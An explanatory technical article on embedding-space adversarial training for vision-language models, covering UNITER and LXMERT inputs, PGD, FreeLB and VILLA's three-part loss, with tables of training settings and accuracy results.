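# Embedding-Space Adversarial Training in Vision-Language Models

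## What does it mean to perturb embeddings instead of pixels and words?

Embedding-space adversarial training trains a neural network to give the right answer despite small changes to its input vectors. At each training step, an algorithm computes the small change that raises the network's error the most, and the network trains on the changed vectors. In a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text together, these vectors represent words and parts of the image. The image and text themselves do not change.

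*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) perturbed embeddings in text classifiers. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to vision-language models to improve accuracy, under the name VILLA. Later researchers used it to defend against deliberate attacks. A method can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the other.

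### From a photo and a question to vectors

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image, such as "What is the dog holding?" for a photo of a dog with a frisbee in its mouth. Around 2020, the leading models all handled this task in much the same way. A typical example is Microsoft's UNITER (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019).

The photo goes first to an object detector, a network that draws boxes around things and labels them. UNITER uses a detector called Faster R-CNN, which Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) trained on Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images with detailed annotations, in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. A small network slides over a map of intermediate image features and proposes boxes that may contain an object. After some boxes are filtered out, further layers classify the contents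 of the remaining ones and adjust their edges. Anderson and colleagues discarded the labels and kept a region feature for every box above a confidence threshold. A region feature is the average of the image features inside the box, a vector of 2,048 numbers. The dog photo yields perhaps a few dozen of these, for regions such as the dog, the frisbee, an ear and a patch of grass. UNITER also takes seven numbers for each box (coordinates, width, height and area), passes them and the region feature through separate learned layers, and sums the results.

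A tokenizer splits the question into words or word pieces, and a lookup table supplies a learned vector for each piece, called the token embedding. UNITER adds a vector for the piece's position in the sentence. Regions and words are now both vectors, each with 768 numbers in the smaller of the two UNITER models, and a single transformer processes them as one sequence. Each transformer layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so the vector for "holding" can include information from the region around the dog's mouth. An extra token at the front doesn't correspond to any word. Its output vector represents the photo and question jointly, and a small classifier uses it to score 3,129 frequent answers and select the one with the highest score.

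UNITER is a one-stream design, whereas *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) has two streams, with nine transformer layers for the sentence alone and five for the detected objects alone. In five more layers, word vectors draw on object vectors and vice versa. By Chen and colleagues' count, which excludes the word-embedding tables, LXMERT has 183 million parameters and the smaller version of UNITER has 86 million. The difference in design hardly matters for perturbations, because both models take the same two inputs, region features and token embeddings. Both also use a frozen detector, meaning that its weights do not change while the model above it trains.

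As Kim, Son and Kim point out in *ViLT* (2021), researchers commonly ran the frozen detector once over the whole dataset and stored the region features, so they did not have to process images during training. Perturbing the stored features avoids running the detector again at every training step, which perturbing pixels would require.

Later models dropped the detector because it was slow and its fixed vocabulary of 1,600 object classes limited what the rest of the model could learn about a picture. Pixel-BERT (2020) replaced it with an ordinary convolutional image network, trained together with the rest of the model. ViLT, by Kim and colleagues, went further. It cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and uses one linear map with 2.4 million parameters to turn each square into a vector. It runs tens of times faster than models with region features, at similar accuracy. Nguyen, Nguyen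 and colleagues (2022) list such models under end-to-end pretraining in their survey *Vision-and-Language Pretraining*.

The change of design also changes what an "image embedding" is. ViLT computes a patch vector from the pixels with a single matrix multiplication, so perturbing the vector is close to perturbing the image. A region feature, by contrast, is the output of a network with about a hundred layers.

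### Pretraining and fine-tuning

These models train in two phases. The first, pretraining, uses images with captions (about 9.6 million pairs for UNITER) and tasks that need no human labels. In masked language modelling, the training program hides 15 percent of the words, and the model has to predict them from the remaining words and the image. In an example from Tan and Bansal, the hidden word is "carrot", which is hard to guess from the rest of the sentence but clear from the image. In image-text matching, the program sometimes swaps in a caption or an image from another pair, and the model has to classify each pair as real or false. UNITER also trains on hidden image regions, but it never hides words and regions together, because the word "dog" and the region showing the dog might then both be hidden. The full set of pretraining tasks raised the smaller UNITER's score on VQA from 67.03,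 without any pretraining, to 72.70.

Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a labelled dataset for one task. For VQA, the labels come from ten human answers per question, and Chen and colleagues needed at most 5,000 update steps. Training a very large model on a fairly small dataset risks overfitting, where the model does well on its training examples but less well on new ones. This concern led Gan and colleagues to use adversarial training in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Any change to training that reduces overfitting is called regularization.

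### Worst-case perturbations

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made one for the image classifier GoogLeNet by shifting every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person cannot see the difference, but the network's label changed.

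If part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$, then shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. Each shift is tiny, but an image has many thousands of pixel values, so their effects add up.

Adversarial training puts such examples into the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

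$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\, \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \,\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the data the model may be given. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets worse. The perturbation $\delta$ must come from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, usually all those whose size $\|\delta\|$, in a stated norm, is at most the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The inner problem is an attack that finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most for each example. Training solves the outer problem by adjusting the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses.

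The scheme assumes that $y$ is still the right answer after the perturbation, so $\epsilon$ has to be small. If the minimum is near zero, almost no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model, but this guarantee doesn't extend to perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation inside the radius and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It takes a step of fixed length in that direction. If the step has gone past the radius, it pulls the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point, and then it repeats the whole thing a few times. (The loss goes up, so "descent" is a slightly confusing name; the search descends on the negative of the loss.) In the form that researchers use for embeddings, one step is

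$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ the step length and $\Pi$ the pulling back.

PGD may well miss the true worst case. To see by how much, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients will probably not do much better. Gan and colleagues rely on this result for their own inner problem. But the evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and very small photos, so it applies only by analogy to a transformer that processes image regions and words.

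### Where the perturbation can enter

In the dog example, $\delta$ could be faint noise added to the photo's pixels, which the detector then processes with the rest of the image. Someone could also change the words, replacing "holding" with "carrying" or misspelling "dog" as "dgo". Alternatively, the training program could leave the photo and sentence unchanged and add a small vector to the region feature of the frisbee or to the token embedding of "holding". Anyone who can upload a photo and type a question can change the pixels and words, but they can't enter a shifted vector that way. Changing the pixels or words to make the model fail is an input-space attack.

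For text, the reason to train against perturbations that no user can send is that words are discrete. Miyato and colleagues note that a model receives each word as a one-hot vector, all zeros except for a single one, which allows no tiny steps. The smallest possible change is a different word or character, and it may change the correct answer, as when changing one word produces "What is the dog chasing?" In *FreeLB*, whose training algorithm for language models VILLA adapts, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) add that it remains unclear how to swap words and be sure that the label still holds without human checks. Adding a short vector to the embedding avoids the problem, if one accepts that a short enough vector preserves the meaning.

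Zhu and colleagues also argue that their embedding-based adversary is strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can reach points that no text produces. This is true if the adversary can move an embedding any distance, but not necessarily if the radius is small. The embedding of "carrying" may lie well outside the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the embedding of "holding". Training would then cover many points that correspond to no word but miss a swap that a user might make.

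Pixels, unlike words, are continuous, so they can be perturbed directly. But adversarial training on pixels tends to lower accuracy on clean images, and Gan and colleagues wanted better final performance "rather than crafting adversarial image examples", so they perturbed the image region features instead. They perturb one modality at a time, image or text, and leave the position information unchanged.

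The perturbation radius is harder to interpret in embedding space than in pixel space. In pixel space, $\epsilon$ corresponds to a number of brightness levels out of 255, and anyone can look at the resulting image. Embeddings have no natural scale, so a model can make a perturbation of fixed size negligible by learning embeddings with very large values. Goodfellow and colleagues saw networks do this when they perturbed hidden layers, and Miyato and colleagues rescaled their word embeddings to prevent it. Zhu and colleagues do not require the rescaling. Region features from a frozen detector cannot grow in this way because training does not change them.

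### Two meanings of "robustness"

Papers on this subject often report that a method improves robustness, but they use the word for two different measurements. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, Li, Gan and Liu (2020) use it for accuracy on nine hard test sets. Some of these contain reworded questions ("What does the dog have in its mouth?"), and others contain edited photos, questions that combine several logical conditions, or answers whose frequencies differ from those in the training data. This is robustness to distribution shift, since the test data differ from the training data but nobody searched for wording that would defeat a particular model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in adversarial machine learning this would be called a kind of generalization. They did not test attacks because no adversarial benchmark was available.

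Mądry and colleagues measure adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under an attack designed against the model. Their best network kept 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photos, against the strongest attack they tried. A fixed test set cannot measure this, because the search for adversarial inputs has to be run again for each model. The literature does not always distinguish adversarial robustness from resistance to noise. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, put both under a single heading in their list of the merits of pretraining.

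### Protection or regularization?

Adversarial training with perturbed pixels can improve both a model's accuracy on ordinary images and its robustness to adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to lower a digit classifier's error on ordinary test images from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, and to 0.78 percent with a larger network. Error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. It is less clear that perturbing embeddings brings both benefits, and Miyato and colleagues did not think it would. They reasoned that a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer, so they proposed their method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier".

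Embedding-space training might still give some protection against pixel attacks, because they can affect the transformer only through the detector's output. Write $g$ for the detector and $\eta$ for the change to the pixels $x$. If $g(x+\eta)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $g(x)$, and the model's loss is low everywhere within that radius, the attack fails. But the detector may magnify an invisible $\eta$ into a shift much larger than $\epsilon$. The attack may also move boxes or make them appear and disappear, and training that adds small vectors to a fixed set of regions doesn't prepare the model for that. Swapping a word replaces one entry of the lookup table with another, so the size of the shift is fixed in advance by the distance between the two entries, which can also exceed $\epsilon$.

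Experiments can therefore settle whether embedding-space adversarial training protects a model against input-space attacks or mainly regularizes it. They have to perturb the pixels and words given to the trained model and count how many of its answers stay correct. A higher score on ordinary test data is compatible with either possibility.

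## How does the training algorithm work?

VILLA's algorithm builds on a much simpler one for text. Miyato and colleagues perturbed the word vectors of a small classifier with a single gradient step. FreeLB took several steps instead and trained on the perturbation at each one. VILLA extended the method to image regions and added a penalty for any change the perturbation causes in the model's predictions.

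### One step on normalised word vectors

The classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes a text one word at a time. On the best-known of its five test datasets, it had to decide whether a film review from IMDB was positive or negative. Let $s$ be the embeddings of all the words in a review, laid end to end as one long vector, and let $y$ be the correct label. The perturbation is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s;\, \hat\theta)$$

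The gradient $g$ points in the direction that increases the correct label's probability fastest, so the perturbation points the opposite way, with length $\epsilon$. If the log-probability were a linear function of $s$, this perturbation would be the exact worst case. The hat on $\theta$ marks a constant copy of the weights, so training treats $r_{\text{adv}}$ as a fixed vector and does not differentiate through the computation that produced it. The network then trains on the sum of two losses, one at $s$ and one at $s + r_{\text{adv}}$.

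A network could lower the second loss without becoming any more stable. Suppose training multiplied every embedding by 100 and divided the next layer's input weights by 100. The classifier would give the same answers as before, but a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ would have a hundredth of its former effect. Miyato and colleagues closed this escape route by feeding the network normalised embeddings:

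$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \big(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2$$

Here $v_k$ is the raw embedding of word $k$ and $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts. Each coordinate of the normalised embeddings has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training texts, however large the raw embeddings grow.

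Normalising the embeddings also makes the radius easier to interpret. The IMDB model used 256-dimensional embeddings, so a typical normalised word vector has a length of about $\sqrt{256} = 16$. A radius of 5 worked well in the experiments, and it applies to the combined perturbation of all the words in a review, which has 239 words on average. The total perturbation is therefore less than a third as long as a single word vector, though the gradient may concentrate most of it on a few words.

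Miyato and colleagues also tested a version that needs no labels, called virtual adversarial training. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's prediction, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no perturbation, so its gradient there is also zero. The algorithm therefore starts from a small random vector and computes the gradient there. This version did best because it can use unlabelled reviews, of which IMDB supplies 50,000. It cut the error rate from 7.39 to 5.91 percent.

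Control experiments replaced the computed perturbations with Gaussian noise, and every adversarial version outperformed every random one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly changes the loss.

### FreeLB: several steps, one update

A single step works poorly if the loss surface is curved. PGD follows the curve with $K$ shorter steps, but each step requires a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Ordinary adversarial training then uses only the final perturbation to update the weights. This takes a lot of computation for a large language model, and most of it is used only to find the perturbation.

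On its way back to the embeddings, however, the backward pass goes through every layer of the network, and it can deliver the gradient for the weights along with the gradient for the perturbation. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps these weight gradients instead of discarding them. For each batch of sentences, with token embeddings $X$, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues runs as follows:

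1. Draw each entry of the starting perturbation $\delta_0$ at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and divide it by $\sqrt{N_\delta}$, where $N_\delta$ is the number of entries. Set the accumulated weight gradient $g_0$ to zero.
2. Run the model on $X + \delta_{t-1}$, compute the loss $L$, and run one backward pass. This gives both $\nabla_\theta L$ and $\nabla_\delta L$.
3. Add a share of the weight gradient to the total: $g_t = g_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\nabla_\theta L$.
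4. Move the perturbation by a step of length $\alpha$ along $\nabla_\delta L$, and pull it back if it has left the radius. The result is $\delta_t$.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights once: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_K$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.

The single update uses the average gradient at $K$ different points around each sentence. A batch $K$ times larger would give the same update if it held every sentence $K$ times, each with a different perturbation, which is why the large batch is called "virtual". In the notes to their code, *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), Zhu and colleagues describe the copies as adversarial examples "within different radiuses around the clean input". The copies of a sentence share its words and label, so the larger batch contains no new data.

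Written as an objective, this is approximately

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\; \max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of perturbations that lie within $t$ steps of the random start and inside the radius. For $t = 0$ that set has one member, the random start itself. So one of the $K$ copies contains plain noise, and the final perturbation $\delta_K$ never contributes to training. The unperturbed sentence doesn't appear at all.

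This matters because $K$ is only 2 or 3 in practice. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, Zhu and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 2$. The random start then has a length of about $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.35. Training uses one copy of each sentence with only this noise and another with the noise plus a single adversarial step of length 0.1. Most of the perturbation's length is random, but the adversarial step probably affects the loss more, for the reason Miyato and colleagues gave.

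Two earlier methods from computer vision also reused the backward pass. FreeAT updates the weights after every ascent step, so each new perturbation is slightly out of date because it was computed for the previous weights. YOPO, like FreeLB, updates the weights once, after the ascent steps, but it adds extra perturbation updates that use only the first part of the network. Zhu and colleagues compared YOPO with FreeLB on three language tasks with the total step length held equal, and YOPO scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower.

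#### What happened to the normalisation

FreeLB perturbs only the word embeddings, which it does not normalise, and leaves the position embeddings unchanged. Without normalisation, the model could in principle reduce the effect of the perturbations by making its embeddings larger. Zhu and colleagues give no reason for omitting normalisation, but a plausible one is that they apply FreeLB only to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model whose later layers were trained on embeddings of a certain scale, which normalising would change, and a short run leaves little time for the embeddings to grow. This argument is weaker for long adversarial pretraining, which VILLA later introduced.

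#### The fixed dropout mask

Dropout is a common regularizer that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero during training. It normally draws a new selection, called a mask, for each forward pass. In FreeLB, each ascent step would then update the perturbation using one masked network, and the next pass would apply it to a different one. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the same mask for all $K$ passes on a batch.

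They measured the effect on three GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-large, a language model, and took the median of five runs:

| Task | Standard fine-tuning | FreeLB, new mask each pass | FreeLB, fixed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 85.61 | 87.14 | 88.13 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 67.57 | 69.31 | 71.12 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 90.69 | 90.93 | 91.42 |

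The fixed mask helped on all three. But runs that differed only in random seed varied by about a point on RTE and CoLA, so the one-point difference on RTE is not firm evidence by itself.

#### How good is the search, and what did it gain?

Mądry and colleagues had shown on small images that PGD reaches nearly the same loss from any starting point. Zhu and colleagues repeated the check on RoBERTa, with a radius of 1 percent of the length of the embeddings, and found that PGD converged to almost the same loss from 100 random starts. This is some evidence that the result carries over to transformers, though only for text. To measure the worst-case loss, they ran PGD for 2,000 steps, whereas training takes two or three. A perturbation found during training therefore raises the loss, but probably by much less than the worst one would.

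On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base, an older and smaller language model, from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, though the FreeLB entry combined seven models for each task. The large gain on CoLA in the table above nearly vanished on the test set, where the combined models scored 68.0 against a baseline of 67.8. Some of the gains also depend on the choice of baseline. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB reached 78.81 percent on development data, 1.25 points above the RoBERTa model that Zhu and colleagues retrained but only 0.38 above RoBERTa's previously published score.

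### VILLA's three-part loss

Gan and colleagues kept FreeLB's accumulated gradients and changed the loss. Let $x_{img}$ be the region features of an image, $x_{txt}$ the token embeddings of the text, and $f_\theta$ the model, whose output is a probability for every possible answer. VILLA minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_{std} + \mathcal{R}_{at} + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}_{kl}\,\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean pair, which FreeLB leaves out:

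$$\mathcal{L}_{std} = L\big(f_\theta(x_{img}, x_{txt}),\, y\big)$$

The second is the adversarial loss. It adds up the worst case for the image and the worst case for the text:

$$\mathcal{R}_{at} = \max_{\|\delta_{img}\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_{img}+\delta_{img},\, x_{txt}),\, y\big) + \max_{\|\delta_{txt}\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_{img},\, x_{txt}+\delta_{txt}),\, y\big)$$

The third compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation:

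$$\mathcal{R}_{kl} = \max_{\|\delta_{img}\|\le\epsilon} L_{kl}\big(f_\theta(x_{img}+\delta_{img},\, x_{txt}),\, f_\theta(x_{img}, x_{txt})\big) + \max_{\|\delta_{txt}\|\le\epsilon} L_{kl}\big(f_\theta(x_{img},\, x_{txt}+\delta_{txt}),\, f_\theta(x_{img}, x_{txt})\big)$$

$L_{kl}$ is the KL divergence taken in both directions, which makes it symmetric:

$$L_{kl}(p,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

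The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the third term counts. (Gan and colleagues write it as $\alpha$, the letter they also use for the step length.)

The KL term penalizes changes to the model's whole answer distribution, including its degree of doubt and the order of its wrong answers. With one correct answer, the adversarial loss depends only on the probability the model gives to that answer. Suppose the model, asked what the dog is holding, gives "frisbee" 0.60, "plate" 0.35 and "sock" 0.05, and a perturbation swaps the last two numbers. If "frisbee" is correct, the adversarial loss stays the same, while $L_{kl}$ rises from 0 to about 1.17. The KL term has the same basis as virtual adversarial training, and Gan and colleagues credit it with VILLA's advantage over plain FreeLB in their comparison.

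The formulas contain four maximisations, but the algorithm runs only two. It keeps one perturbation for the image and one for the text, and updates each to increase the sum of its adversarial loss and its KL divergence.

#### Why one modality at a time

Neither term combines a perturbed image with perturbed text. Gan and colleagues justify this by saying that the two modalities differ in character. Two of the four conference reviewers asked what would happen if both were perturbed at once, and a footnote in the final version of the paper reports similar performance. Gan and colleagues had first guessed that perturbing both would help by making the adversarial examples more diverse, but perturbing either one alone already gave most of the benefit.

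### One training step for a photo and a question

For the photo of the dog with a frisbee, the question "What is the dog holding?", and $K = 3$, the training program loads the photo's stored region features and looks up the question's token embeddings. It then draws two random perturbations, one with the same shape as the region features and one with the same shape as the token embeddings. It does not change the position embeddings, which encode each box's location in the photo and each word's position in the question.

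In the first round, the model processes the clean pair and outputs a probability for each candidate answer. It does the same for the perturbed regions with the clean question, and for the clean regions with the perturbed question. The program scores all three outputs against the correct answer, "frisbee", and computes the symmetric KL divergence between the clean pair's output and each of the other two.

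Backward passes compute the gradients of these losses. The program adds a third of the weight gradient to a running total without updating the weights yet. It moves the image and text perturbations one step each in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls either one back if it has gone beyond the radius.

The second and third rounds repeat these steps, each starting with the perturbations from the previous round. The program then updates the weights once, using the accumulated gradient. This update changes the transformer, the table of token embeddings, and the small network that scores the answers. The program discards both perturbations and starts the search from new random vectors the next time the same photo comes up.

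The search does not use the detector, and gradients stop at the region features. The search therefore cannot test whether any photo could produce the features it finds, and the detector might never output them for this dog or any other.

Pretraining uses the same steps, with the pretraining task's target as $y$. VILLA applies adversarial training to masked language modelling and image-text matching, but not to UNITER's task of predicting hidden image regions.

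### Settings

All of VILLA's experiments use three ascent steps. Gan and colleagues chose the step length and the weight $\lambda$ separately for each task and model size during fine-tuning:

| Task | Step length, base / large | Weight λ, base / large |
|---|---|---|
| VQA: questions about a photo | 0.001 / 0.001 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| VCR: commonsense reasoning about a scene | 0.01 / 0.1 | 1.5 / 1.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photos? | 0.0005 / 0.01 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
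| SNLI-VE: does a photo imply a sentence? | 0.003 / 0.001 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| RefCOCO: find the region a phrase describes | 0.005 / 0.001 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| Flickr30k: match photos and captions | 0.01 / 0.01 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

The longest step is 200 times the shortest. Even on a single task, NLVR2, the large model's steps are 20 times as long as the base model's.

Gan and colleagues name the step length, the number of steps and the weight as the only settings they add to UNITER's, and they give no value for the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The step length still limits the adversarial part of the perturbation. With three rounds, training uses the random start and the results of the first two moves, so on VQA the search gets at most 0.002 away from where it began. FreeLB's step lengths on most GLUE tasks were between 0.025 and 0.15, so VILLA's search on VQA looks very local, though the comparison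 is rough because the models' vectors may differ in scale. Leaving out the radius matters little for a method meant to raise accuracy, but it would be a serious omission in a defence, where the radius is the size of the largest perturbation the model has trained to withstand.

### What "free" saves, and what it doesn't

Ordinary adversarial training with $K$-step PGD needs $K$ forward-backward passes to find the perturbation and another to train on it. FreeLB needs $K$ passes in total, all of which contribute to the weight update. With $K = 3$, that is three passes instead of four. "Free" refers to the weight gradients, which Zhu and colleagues say add almost no overhead. This slightly understates the overhead, because computing the weight gradient in a linear layer takes an extra matrix multiplication, about as much work as the forward pass through that layer.

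Standard training needs only one pass per update. Zhu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that FreeLB "still takes significant overhead", and Gan and colleagues state that VILLA requires $K$ times as much computation as UNITER. Their algorithm as printed requires more than that. With $K = 3$ and a separate pass for each modality, it makes six perturbed passes and at least one clean pass. However, their footnote about perturbing both modalities describes the usual procedure as alternating between them. If each batch perturbs only the image or only the text, the count drops to three perturbed passes and one clean pass, which is close to the stated $K$.

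An adversarial step takes three times the computation of a standard step, so VILLA uses adversarial steps for only part of pretraining. UNITER-base trains for 200,000 standard steps. VILLA replaces the last 100,000 with adversarial steps, which brings the total to the equivalent of 400,000 standard steps, twice UNITER's computation. For the large model, Gan and colleagues limited adversarial training to the last 75,000 of 500,000 steps to save time, which adds 30 percent by the same calculation. They also tried adversarial training for all 200,000 steps of the base model, which would triple the computation, but this improved the VQA score by only 0.1 points after adversarial fine-tuning. For VCR, they added 60,000 adversarial steps on the task's own training data before fine-tuning.

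One reviewer worried that VILLA had simply trained for longer than UNITER. For the main pretraining phase, the schedule addresses this concern by giving both models the same number of weight updates, but it does not equalise the computation per update.

Li and colleagues later tried to avoid the repeated ascent steps altogether with MANGO, which trains a small network to generate the noise.

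## How much does it raise accuracy on ordinary test data?

VILLA raised UNITER's main scores by 0.5 to 3 points, depending on the task. Gan and colleagues compared the two on six tasks, at both model sizes. The models had the same architecture, pretraining data and region features, so they differed mainly in training procedure.

| Task | What the model has to do | Base: UNITER → VILLA | Large: UNITER → VILLA |
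|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | Answer a question about a photo | 72.91 → 73.67 | 74.02 → 74.87 |
| VCR (Q→AR) | Choose the right answer about a film scene, and the right reason for it | 58.2 → 60.6 | 62.8 → 65.7 |
| NLVR2 | Judge whether a sentence is true of two photos | 77.85 → 79.30 | 79.98 → 81.47 |
| SNLI-VE | Judge whether a photo implies a sentence, contradicts it or does neither | 78.28 → 79.03 | 79.38 → 80.02 |
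| Flickr30k, image retrieval | Rank the right photo first for a caption | 72.52 → 74.74 | 75.56 → 76.26 |
| Flickr30k, text retrieval | Rank a right caption first for a photo | 85.90 → 86.60 | 87.30 → 87.90 |
| RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg | Find the region that a phrase describes | 81.80 → 82.59 | 82.43 → 82.96 |

The last row is a plain average of the sixteen scores that Gan and colleagues list for the three region-finding datasets. On VCR, the model picks one of four answers and then one of four reasons, and a question counts as correct under Q→AR only if both choices are right. Random guessing would score about 6 percent.

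VILLA improved UNITER-base about two thirds as much as moving to UNITER-large did on VQA, NLVR2 and SNLI-VE, and about half as much on VCR. UNITER-large has three and a half times as many parameters as UNITER-base and took about four times as much computation to pretrain. VILLA doesn't make the finished model bigger or slower, because it adds perturbations only during training.

The gains are uneven. On VQA, the base model improved by 1.2 points on counting questions but only 0.4 on yes/no questions. Among the region-finding datasets, the base model gained 1.5 points on RefCOCOg, while the large model gained 0.1 on RefCOCO+, where one of its six scores fell slightly. Retrieval improved at the top of the ranking but not always further down. With VILLA, the base model ranked the right photo in its top ten 95.82 percent of the time, compared with 96.08 percent without it.

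Some of the differences are also small. The Flickr30k test set has 1,000 photos, so the base model's 0.70-point gain in text retrieval amounts to seven photos, which could easily be due to chance.

### Which parts of the method matter

To separate the effects of the two training phases, Gan and colleagues trained versions of the base model with adversarial training in only one of them:

| | UNITER | Pretraining only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
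|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 72.70 | 73.03 | 73.29 | 73.59 |
| VCR (Q→AR) | 57.31 | 57.82 | 59.08 | 59.75 |
| NLVR2 | 77.85 | 78.44 | 78.84 | 79.30 |
| Flickr30k, image retrieval | 72.52 | 73.76 | 73.46 | 74.74 |
| Average of all 11 scores | 78.06 | 78.57 | 78.88 | 79.21 |

On average, adversarial pretraining added 0.51 points, adversarial fine-tuning 0.82, and the two together 1.15. The average covers six tasks, but VCR and retrieval each contribute three scores. With one score per task, the gains are about 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4. The VQA and VCR scores here come from different test splits than those in the first table.

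Adversarial training also takes less compute during fine-tuning, which lasts a few thousand steps, compared with 200,000 for pretraining. Adversarial fine-tuning alone gives about 70 percent of the total gain. Retrieval is the only task in the table that adversarial pretraining helped more than adversarial fine-tuning did.

For the large model, Gan and colleagues ran the same comparison only on VQA and VCR, and reported average gains of 1.48 points from pretraining and 2.21 from fine-tuning. Both figures are too high because of an arithmetic error. The four UNITER scores average 73.32, not the printed 72.32, so the gains are about 0.48 and 1.21, close to those of the base model.

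#### Images or words

Which modality the training perturbs makes little difference to accuracy. The base model scored 73.50 on VQA with only words perturbed, 73.50 with only image regions perturbed, and 73.59 when training alternated between the two. Its three VCR scores were within a tenth of a point of each other. The large model benefited somewhat more from perturbing both, scoring 65.18 on VCR, compared with 64.63 for words only and 64.51 for regions only.

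In an early test, the base model scored only 73.15 on VQA when regions and words were perturbed in the same pass, lower than when either was perturbed alone. The published paper, however, reports similar performance for joint and single-modality perturbation. Too much noise at once may explain the lower score in the early test.

#### FreeLB and the KL term

FreeLB alone barely improved VQA accuracy. During fine-tuning, it raised the base model's score from 72.70 to 72.82, while VILLA's version raised it to 73.29. The large model's score rose from 73.82 to 73.87 with FreeLB and to 74.32 with VILLA. Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL term.

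This explanation fits VQA better than VCR. On VCR, FreeLB alone raised the base model from 57.31 to 58.73, which is 70 percent of the gain from VILLA's fine-tuning. The comparison also doesn't isolate the KL term, because VILLA adds both that term and a loss on the unperturbed example. A run with the clean loss but without the KL term would separate their effects, but Gan and colleagues don't report one.

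#### A second architecture

VILLA's fine-tuning also improved LXMERT, the model with separate streams for words and objects, so the benefit is not limited to UNITER's design. Gan and colleagues skipped adversarial pretraining for LXMERT because of the computation it required. With adversarial fine-tuning alone, the score rose from 72.52 to 73.18 on VQA, from 60.28 to 61.12 on GQA (a dataset of compositional questions about photos) and from 74.75 to 75.73 on NLVR2. The average gain across both test splits of the three tasks was 0.88 points.

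### Was the comparison fair?

One of the four conference reviewers of Gan and colleagues' VILLA paper doubted the accuracy gain. The reviewer understood VILLA to start from UNITER's saved weights, which would give it more optimisation steps in total, and asked for a baseline with a similar total. The reviewer also noticed that Gan and colleagues fine-tuned VILLA-base on VQA with batches of 5,120, whereas the UNITER paper gives 10,240.

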